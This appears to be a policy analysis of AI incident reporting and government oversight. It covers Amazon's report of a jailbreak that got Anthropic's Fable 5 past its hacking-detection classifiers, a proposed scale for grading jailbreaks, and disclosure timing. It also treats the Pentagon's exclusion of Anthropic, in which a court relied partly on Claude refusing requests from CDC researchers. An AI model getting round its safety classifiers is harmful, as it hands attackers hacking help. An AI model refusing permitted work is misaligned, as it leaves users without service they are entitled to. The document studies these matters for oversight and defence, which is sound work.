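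An authority may learn more by giving up some of its power to punish companies that report incidents. A regulator may have no way of learning that a model entered a server for an hour and left, and when only the company holds the evidence, a penalty for silence is rarely a threat. Some object that nobody should be rewarded for doing what the law already requires, but that requirement is hard to enforce when the regulator can't detect the incident itself.

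It is also unclear how independent of a company's report a later investigation would be, because officials who have read the report know which logs to ask for. Letting them use whatever those logs contain would leave the company with little protection from its own report, but forbidding that use could let a company protect its worst records by mentioning them in a report. CIRCIA's protection depends on the source of the information. Regulators may not base an enforcement action on information they obtained solely through a company's report to CISA. If the company does not report and CISA has to issue a subpoena, CISA may pass the answers to regulators and prosecutors.

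Australia is also considering tougher penalties. The rapid review suggested a possible offence of failing to prevent harm, which could apply to a developer that took no reasonable measures to stop its model from causing damage (UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*). HeadTopics reports that the government is expected to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties. If that protection does not cover the new offence, a company's lawyers will advise it to put as little as possible in its report. If the protection ends at the deadline, a lab that discovers on day four that it should have reported on day three has a reason to say nothing. Protection that shrinks with each week of delay would avoid this.

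American aviation has the best-known scheme of this kind. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The scheme does not protect deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. It would need changes for AI, because removing names hides one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but with only half a dozen frontier labs, rivals could guess who wrote almost any report. It would be easier to keep the rule that excludes deliberate violations. For example, a lab would lose its protection if it left an agent running after its monitors had flagged a break-in, but not if it stopped the agent and called the victim.

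Protection from regulators doesn't prevent lawsuits or the loss of customers, so companies will remain cautious about what they put in writing. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting duty. It would cause them some embarrassment, but it would also require their competitors to disclose incidents, and a company that met a legal deadline would be harder to accuse of a cover-up.

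## Raising an alarm about a partner's model

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic. Amazon invests in Anthropic and hosts and resells its models. Incident reports usually come from the company whose system failed, but this warning came from a business partner. By the end of that week, the US government had forced the model off the market worldwide.

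### What the documents establish

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its early-access scheme for defenders. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block what look like requests for help with hacking or answers that provide it.

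At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries Bloomberg's account of the text. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

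The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending Fable a test message about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

A second letter, dated 26 June, allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, but Fable remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June Lutnick announced on X that the department had withdrawn the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic began restoring access the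 next day and said Fable would return to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible.

The controls ended with conditions. Lutnick's letter, according to a Reuters report carried by DW, said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The promise to report malicious activity resembles an incident-reporting duty, but it binds only Anthropic.

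Anthropic also confirmed that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The company did not say in its statement who told the government.

### How the warning reached the government

The rest of the story comes mostly from unnamed people. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest version. It reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the flaw. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call that Amazon had scheduled for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's leading models.

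Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes the warning sound more deliberate. According to Axios, Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Both versions could be true, but the story of the chance remark comes from two sources familiar with Amazon, who might prefer readers to think the warning was unplanned.

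Amazon has not confirmed either version. Its spokesperson said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, also declined to confirm or deny Jassy's role when a House committee questioned him in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call." He said the department had evaluated the risk of making the model widely available.

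The warning very likely had some effect, since the order arrived about a day after Jassy's reported conversation with Bessent. But the government already had other concerns. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them that it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Amazon's warning therefore probably influenced the timing of the order more than officials' willingness to issue it.

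### The accounts side by side

The White House adviser David Sacks gave the administration's version on X the day after the order. He claimed that officials had acted reluctantly, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Insider.gr's *Amazon*, a Greek version of a Reuters story.

| Question | Anthropic's side | The administration's side | Amazon's side |
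|---|---|---|---|
| How serious was the flaw? | Narrow, with results that other public models could match | A national security threat | No public assessment |
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | A 1 pm call that gave it 90 minutes to act and no details (unnamed source) | Hours of talks early on Friday (unnamed official) | No comment |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | It thought a recall unjustified but obeyed the order | It refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Sacks) | No comment |
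| Did Amazon's warning prompt the order? | The order came after officials learned of Amazon's report | The order rested on the department's own evaluation (Kessler) | Would not confirm any talks |

Anthropic has published the most evidence on how serious the flaw was. In Amazon's tests, Fable found some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that at least eight other models could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. The testing found no "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

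Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris of Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. Other security experts wrote to the administration, saying that leading models from other labs had the same weakness.

The administration answered that Fable's underlying model was more dangerous than the others. An official told Axios that no other company's model passed the bar Mythos had set. If so, a way around Fable's safeguards could matter more than the same method used on a weaker model, even if the first results were unimpressive. Anthropic's comparison only partly addresses this, because it covers the tasks in Amazon's report and not harder ones that someone might have attempted with the same method. But the government has not published the tests behind its view, so the public evidence favours Anthropic.

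The dispute over whether Anthropic refused to act is partly about what "refused to act" means. Both sides' accounts imply that Anthropic left Fable running when officials first asked it to take the model down. It is less clear whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw, because the eventual fix was a new classifier, which it could hardly have trained and tested in 90 minutes.

In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official says that CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's first fix inadequate and asked for more changes. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Perhaps the testers thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted one gap closed. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than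 before.

### An export control on a model already in use

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler told the House committee that such letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. This lets the government act within a day.

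It is doubtful whether the law allows this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but barred foreign nationals of every country. Jimmy Goodrich, an export-control expert at the University of California, complained that the order even stopped Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*.

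The harder legal question is what Anthropic exports when a foreigner uses Fable. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

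Commerce could reply that users can copy a model from its answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with ordinary software, whose source code a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct from the machine-readable program. The rules still don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make an answer from Fable one. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

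Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also wrote to Lutnick to ask whether his department had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and whether it had tested other models by the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office (2026)). Their questions are a good checklist for any future order of this kind.

The legal doubts may not restrain the government much, because a lab that loses its best model on a Friday evening can't wait months for a court to rule. Kessler said that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't use the voluntary testing framework, which makes the framework seem less voluntary. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime".

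Before contacting the US government, a cloud provider has to consider that it may prompt a much broader response than the narrow fix it wants. The letter covered two entire models and almost all foreign nationals worldwide, and had no provision for addressing only a single jailbreak.

### Amazon's interests in Anthropic

Amazon first invested in Anthropic in 2023 and had put in about $8 billion by early 2026. In an April filing, Amazon valued its stake at about $74.2 billion, made up of $42.2 billion in notes that convert into shares and $32 billion in nonvoting preferred stock, according to Fortune (2026). That figure assumed Anthropic was worth $380 billion. By June, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and Amazon had invested another $5 billion and committed up to $20 billion more. Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in its latest quarter, according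 to another Fortune (2026) article.

Amazon also earns money from Anthropic as a customer. Anthropic has committed to spending at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, which cites Anthropic's October prospectus. That averages at least $11 billion a year. Amazon has to compete for further business, because Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI by 2029.

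| Amazon's position | Reason to raise an alarm | Reason to keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | A serious attack with Fable could cost the stake far more than an early warning | Bad news could lower Anthropic's value shortly before it sells shares to the public |
| Host | Amazon could be blamed for what its customers do on its machines | An angry customer may take its next contract to another provider |
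| Reseller | Customers expect Amazon to sell safe products | Amazon loses sales whenever the model is unavailable |
| Government supplier | Officials would resent learning later that Amazon had known | Foreign customers may wonder what else Amazon tells Washington |
| Competitor | A rival's trouble may help Amazon's own models | Officials may ask whether Amazon's models have the same flaw |

Each of Amazon's positions gives it a reason to speak and a reason to keep quiet, so its motive can't be inferred from its interests. Even its investment, which looks like the clearest reason for silence, could favor speaking, depending on how much value an alarm would cut and how much risk it would remove. Suppose that raising the alarm would lower the value of the April stake by 2%, or about $1.5 billion, and that a major attack using Fable would lower it by 30%, or about $22 billion. An investor who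 cared only about money would speak up if doing so reduced the chance of such an attack by more than about seven percentage points.

The result also doesn't show what Amazon wanted. The US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, so Jassy had no precedent for a conversation on Thursday leading to a global shutdown on Friday. Herrera and Nolan think he almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration, but say it is unclear whether he expected export controls. Internal messages might settle the question. Amazon's researchers could have been right about the flaw regardless of what their chief executive hoped to achieve.

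### Whom to tell first

Amazon expects coordinated disclosure when somebody finds a flaw in its own products. Outside researchers who want a reward for finding a flaw in one of its devices must report it to Amazon first and may not tell a third party without Amazon's consent. Herrera and Nolan's account suggests that Amazon reported its findings about Fable to Anthropic first, but nothing suggests that it asked for Anthropic's consent before telling the government.

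That doesn't make Amazon's decision wrong. A researcher who accepts a reward also accepts its terms, and a government responsible for national security is different from a newspaper or a rival company. Giving a lab a veto over what its partners may tell the authorities would also be dangerous. A cloud provider should be free to go straight to the government if attackers are already using the flaw, or if the lab ignores the report.

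A chief executive who calls a cabinet secretary rather than CAISI is more likely to prompt a decision before anyone has checked the claim. Bessent was a natural choice in one respect, because he had led the administration's response to Mythos and worried about attacks on banks. But the Treasury doesn't test frontier models. CAISI could have tried to repeat Amazon's result, compared Fable with other models and asked Anthropic for its reply.

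A cloud provider and a lab could therefore agree in advance on the steps for raising a concern. The provider's researchers would first send their evidence to a named security contact at the lab. If the two companies still disagreed after a fixed time, they would send CAISI the original report and the lab's answer together. The provider could also stop selling the model on its own platform while it waited. This would affect only its own customers, and the lost sales would show officials that the concern was serious.

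Since June, Anthropic has built part of such a channel. It announced a programme where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It also announced a team to monitor important reporting channels day and night, and promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. But all of this depends on Anthropic judging a report significant. If the finder thinks a flaw is dangerous and Anthropic thinks it is minor, as happened in June, the finder still has to decide whether to contact the government.

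### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers block some harmless requests, to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It calls a jailbreak minor if the jailbreak only gets answers to requests inside that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous ability, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. Anthropic said on 30 June that every reported jailbreak of Fable was minor by this measure.

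A government is unlikely to rely on a lab's grading of its own model. So Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The group is also trying to agree on what counts as a universal jailbreak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The first proposal scores a jailbreak on four questions:

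- Capability gain: how much more can an attacker do than with existing tools, including weaker AI models?
- Breadth: how many different hacking tasks does the technique unlock?
- Ease of weaponisation: how little work does it take to turn the result into an attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can someone else learn the technique?

The June announcement gave no rule for combining the scores, and simple rules can give similar results for jailbreaks that differ greatly in severity. Suppose one jailbreak gives an attacker almost nothing new but is easy to find and use, so it scores 1, 2, 8 and 7 out of 10. Another gives an expert rare hacking abilities but is hard to find and use, so it scores 9, 8, 1 and 2. Their averages are 4.5 and 5, and multiplying the scores as fractions of 10 gives 0.011 and 0.014. Yet the first is a nuisance, while the second could be very valuable to a foreign intelligence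 service with plenty of experts and time.

It would be better to first use capability gain and breadth to decide whether a jailbreak is dangerous, and then use the other two scores to decide how fast to respond. Amazon's finding would then rank low if Anthropic's tests were right, even though Anthropic officials reportedly called the jailbreak relatively simple.

Capability gain also has a weakness. If five labs' models all give the same dangerous answer, each lab can truthfully say that its model adds little to what attackers can already get elsewhere. That doesn't justify leaving all five unrepaired, though it is a fair argument against shutting down only one, since attackers would switch to the other four. A cloud provider that finds a jailbreak should therefore try it on other models, including its own, and tell every affected lab.

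The cloud providers drafting the scale also have conflicts of interest, because they invest in some labs and compete with others. CAISI could reduce the problem by choosing the test tasks and running them on every lab's model.

### How long to wait

Waiting gives a lab time to fix a flaw, but it also gives attackers time to find it. If the chance that an attacker finds the flaw is the same each day, then

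Chance of discovery during the wait = 1 − (1 − daily chance)^days

With a daily chance of 1%, the risk is 3% over three days, 17% over 18 days and 60% over 90 days. With a daily chance of 5%, the risk reaches 60% in 18 days, as long as the export controls on Fable lasted. The daily chance is probably fairly high for a simple jailbreak of a popular model, because so many people are trying unusual prompts.

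Labs should also need less time to get a fix to users than ordinary software companies, whose customers have to install each patch. When a lab updates the classifiers on its own servers, every user there gets the new version at once, though the lab also has to make sure the fix reaches any cloud provider that resells the model. So a waiting period of days makes sense for a serious jailbreak, and it could be weeks for a minor one.

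But a repair won't stop every jailbreak, and Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model immune to them. If a filter misses 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The lab therefore also has to notice accounts that keep trying. Anthropic required customers to let it keep Fable data for 30 days, partly for this purpose. It can also use the data to check whether anybody used a jailbreak before its finder reported it. Companies whose software runs on customers' own computers usually can't check this for flaws in their programs.

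Publishing the details of a jailbreak after a lab has blocked it is also riskier than publishing those of an ordinary software flaw, which do little harm to users who have installed the patch. The jailbreak may still work on another lab's model, or on a freely downloadable one that nobody can update centrally. The finder can publish the severity and the dates without the technique.

### What to declare

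Officials who receive a warning like Amazon's should know what the sender could gain from it. A provider could attach a one-page statement that gives:

- its investment in the lab, and its hosting and resale contracts;
- any models of its own that compete with the lab's;
- the results of the same test on those models and on other labs' models;
- how its researchers got access to the model;
- when it told the lab, and what the lab replied.

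The test results are probably the most useful item. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. Comparable results from several models would have let officials check that concern and made it harder to accuse Amazon of singling out one company.

After customers around the world lost access to a product, Amazon could have published when its researchers found the flaw, when they told Anthropic and when the company told the government, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. There is a case for keeping its conversation with the government private, because companies may stop giving warnings if every call becomes a news story. Some Amazon employees were already joking that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic.

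## Selling to a government that also oversees the seller

When Amazon warned officials about Fable in June 2026, it was also one of the US government's main suppliers of computing. Anthropic sold to the government too, and was suing the Defense Department at the time. The government can investigate both companies, restrict their products and tell other suppliers to avoid them. But it can't easily stop buying from them, because it has no frontier model of its own.

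### How a model reaches a government user

A cloud service normally needs FedRAMP approval before a civilian agency can use it. The programme's highest level, for systems where a breach could do severe damage, has about 400 requirements. An independent assessor checks that the service meets them, and the provider keeps reporting on them afterwards.

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, adds its own impact levels (IL), based on the data a service will hold:

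| Level | What the service may hold |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and other low-risk information |
| IL4 | Sensitive but unclassified information, such as health records |
| IL5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including some national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret |
| Outside the scale | Top Secret information, which needs separate approval |

An approval covers the buildings, networks, login system and staff as well as the software. A lab that installs its model on a cloud provider's approved government service can rely on the provider's approval for most of this and has to document only its own part. A lab that used its own servers would have to prove everything itself.

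Classified work needs a classified region, a set of data centres cut off from the internet and run by staff with security clearances. Amazon opened the first commercial one for the CIA in 2014, and Microsoft, Google and Oracle have since built classified services. A lab could hardly justify building its own region just to sell to a few agencies.

An agency can buy a model in two main ways. It can choose one from the catalogue of a cloud provider or defence contractor it already pays, which avoids a new tender. It can also contract directly with the lab, but this usually still involves a cloud provider because the model needs an approved place to run.

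Anthropic's case shows how a frontier lab comes to sell to government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners' platforms. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received approval for FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5.

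Anthropic has no access to a model after delivering it to the department, so it can't see the department's prompts, change the model or switch it off. It can provide improvements only by delivering a new model, which cloud providers and the department test before anyone uses it in operations.

A cloud provider decides whether to carry a lab's model in its classified catalogue and how soon to install the next version, and it helps test what it installs. Google and Microsoft also sell their own models, so they may be slow to promote a competitor's. A lab can protect itself by using several providers, but only a few companies run classified clouds.

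### What the contracts are worth

Government contracts usually set a ceiling on what the government may spend, and actual payments can be far lower. In June 2025, the Defense Department announced an award of up to $200 million to OpenAI but committed only about $2 million at the start. A month later it announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google and xAI.

| Contract | Ceiling | Average per year at the ceiling | Supplier's yearly revenue around that time |
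|---|---|---|---|
| CIA cloud, 2013 (Amazon) | $600 million over ten years | $60 million | About $3 billion (Amazon Web Services) |
| Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, December 2022 (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle) | $9 billion until mid-2028 | About $1.6 billion, shared by four | $108 billion in 2024 (Amazon Web Services alone) |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | $200 million over about a year | $200 million | About $10 billion |
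| Anthropic, July 2025 | $200 million over two years | $100 million | About $5 billion |

An equal quarter of the Pentagon's joint cloud contract would bring Amazon about $400 million a year, less than 0.5% of its cloud sales in 2024. The awards to OpenAI and Anthropic could have added at most about 2% to their revenue. Anthropic has since grown so much that its November 2026 share offering raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the ceiling of its Pentagon award.

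The government's power over a lab comes mainly from its influence on the lab's other customers. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both offered their services to federal agencies for a nominal $1, so they evidently wanted something other than the money. A government customer reassures other customers, and thousands of defence contractors prefer tools they can also use in their government work. Anthropic told the California court that a full ban would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most its own government contract could bring in a year.

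### Two restrictions on the use of Claude

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed some uses that its ordinary terms did not, including offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without human control. The Pentagon accepted these terms for well over a year.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

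Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, so a lawful programme could still collect far more about Americans than its users intended. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

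The Pentagon's main argument was about who decides how the military uses AI. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful uses. The Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, said Anthropic had suggested at a December meeting that officials could call it to ask for an exception. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on such a call.

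The Pentagon also denied wanting the forbidden uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and said the department did not want autonomous weapons that "operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two restrictions would have had little effect on its work. But "mass surveillance" and "human involvement" have no agreed definition, and neither side wanted to let the other define them.

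On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

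### The ban and the clouds that carry Claude

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

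Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military and all sell access to Claude. Taken literally, the order would have required them to stop selling Claude to anyone, including hospitals and banks, and to stop renting Anthropic the machines Claude runs on. Amazon and Google would also have had to reconsider their investments in Anthropic.

The order could also have hurt the Pentagon, because Amazon might have chosen to keep Anthropic's business instead. Anthropic has since promised Amazon $11 billion or more a year, which is over 25 times an equal share of the joint cloud contract, although Amazon sells the government much more than that contract covers. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law allowed such a sweeping ban, and Judge Rita Lin noted in her order that Hegseth never withdrew the ban.

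The formal designation of 3 March was narrower. It excluded Anthropic's products from work for the Defense Department, whether Anthropic supplied them directly or through another company. Two days later the department's chief information officer gave the department's offices 180 days to remove the products. A cloud provider could keep Claude in its general catalogue but had to separate it from defence work. This is harder than removing a catalogue entry, because the provider's engineers may also have used Claude to write software that the military runs. Trade associations told the court that their members lacked clear guidance on products built partly with Claude's help.

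Before the courts ruled, more than a hundred businesses asked Anthropic what the ban meant for them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

### What the other labs accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal on the day of the ban. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in that deal was "safety theater", but he was not neutral, since Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had just lost the business.

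By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The fact sheet doesn't include the terms, but Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so the eight presumably accepted it in some form. A company could accept the clause and still train its model to refuse certain requests, or negotiate technical controls.

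### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation on 8 April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
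|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage or other subversion | Sabotage or other manipulation |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | A harmless error |
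| Result | Designation, government-wide ban and boycott unlawful | Exclusion from Defense Department work lawful |

Lin found no reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. The government had dropped its claim that the company could interfere with a model already in use, and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models. She also found that the timing undermined the official explanation, because on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

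The appeals judges were applying a different law, so they did not dispute her conclusions. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that they saw the question as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The key step in their reasoning, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, was that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" its design. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

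The majority's evidence is weaker than it first appears. The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority also relied on Anthropic's reported objection to a military operation, but no one disputed in the California case that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object.

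This reading of "manipulate" matters to every lab because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would still have to show that a particular lab's refusals threatened national security and that milder measures would not work. But the safeguards that CAISI and UK AISI test before a release could now help justify excluding a supplier. Anthropic warns that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

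### Where the case stands

Civilian agencies can use Claude again, but the Defense Department can keep it out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Contractors don't have to remove it until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. For a cloud provider, this means keeping Claude available to most customers while being ready to remove it from a defence service at short notice.

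Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court agrees, Anthropic's win in California only partly helps contractors because, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had to win only once.

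Relations have not improved. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two restrictions described in the California case. Asked whether the Pentagon still uses Claude, he said it does not use it for "war activities", which does not exclude other uses.

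### The contract rules in NSPM-11

While both cases were pending, Trump signed NSPM-11, which makes the Pentagon's position policy for defence and intelligence agencies. Breaking Defense interpreted the memorandum as an invitation to every AI company except Anthropic.

Section 2(c) tells agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or "materially modify" one without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule seems aimed at labs, but cloud providers are more able to do what it forbids. The evidence in the California case indicates that Anthropic cannot switch off a model it has delivered, whereas a cloud provider runs the machines and could do so in minutes. Any company that operates a server can turn it off, so a provider can only promise not to use that ability.

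The approval rule could also delay security fixes. A provider that finds a dangerous flaw normally patches it at once, and a lab that discovers a jailbreak wants to install a better filter. If either change counts as material, the company must get approval first. Contracts could avoid the delay by approving emergency fixes in advance and requiring the company to report each one within hours.

Under Section 3(b), agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policies in Section 2. The memorandum doesn't specify how many incidents make a pattern. The requirement includes contracts under which the company is only a subcontractor, so a cloud provider could have to remove a lab's model even if the provider itself had done nothing wrong. An agency can terminate "for convenience", which requires no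 fault, or "for default", which blames the supplier and can make it pay for a replacement.

The memorandum's one-year waivers can cover urgent operations, testing and sharing threat intelligence, so an agency could drop a lab as a supplier and still test its models or warn it about hackers. The agency head must report each waiver to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

Nguyen and Horowitz describe a strategy in which agencies offer contracts and security help, threaten to terminate contracts, and sign up several rivals to avoid depending on any single company.

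EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays lip service to civil liberties. The memorandum does forbid "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but Amodei was worried about surveillance that existing law permits.

### Mythos at the NSA

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which began removing Anthropic's products in March. Yet in April, according to news reports cited in the California case, the NSA was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos. The White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it, and on 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. Breaking Defense notes that NSPM-11's waivers could cover the NSA's use of Mythos.

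A government can, without contradiction, reject one model for weapons and use another to find flaws in its own software, because a refusal during that search would not endanger soldiers. But the NSA's use of an Anthropic model is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody could trust Anthropic not to secretly sabotage its products, since sabotage would be just as dangerous in the NSA's networks. The simplest explanation is that the NSA wanted the best tool available and in April had no equally good alternative.

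### Do contracts buy cooperation and candour?

A company that wants to keep a government customer has reason to answer the customer's questions. Anthropic accepted 18 months of vetting, and Microsoft made more of its security logs free after the 2023 email breach. Amazon's warning about Fable may be another example, though Amazon's motives are unclear.

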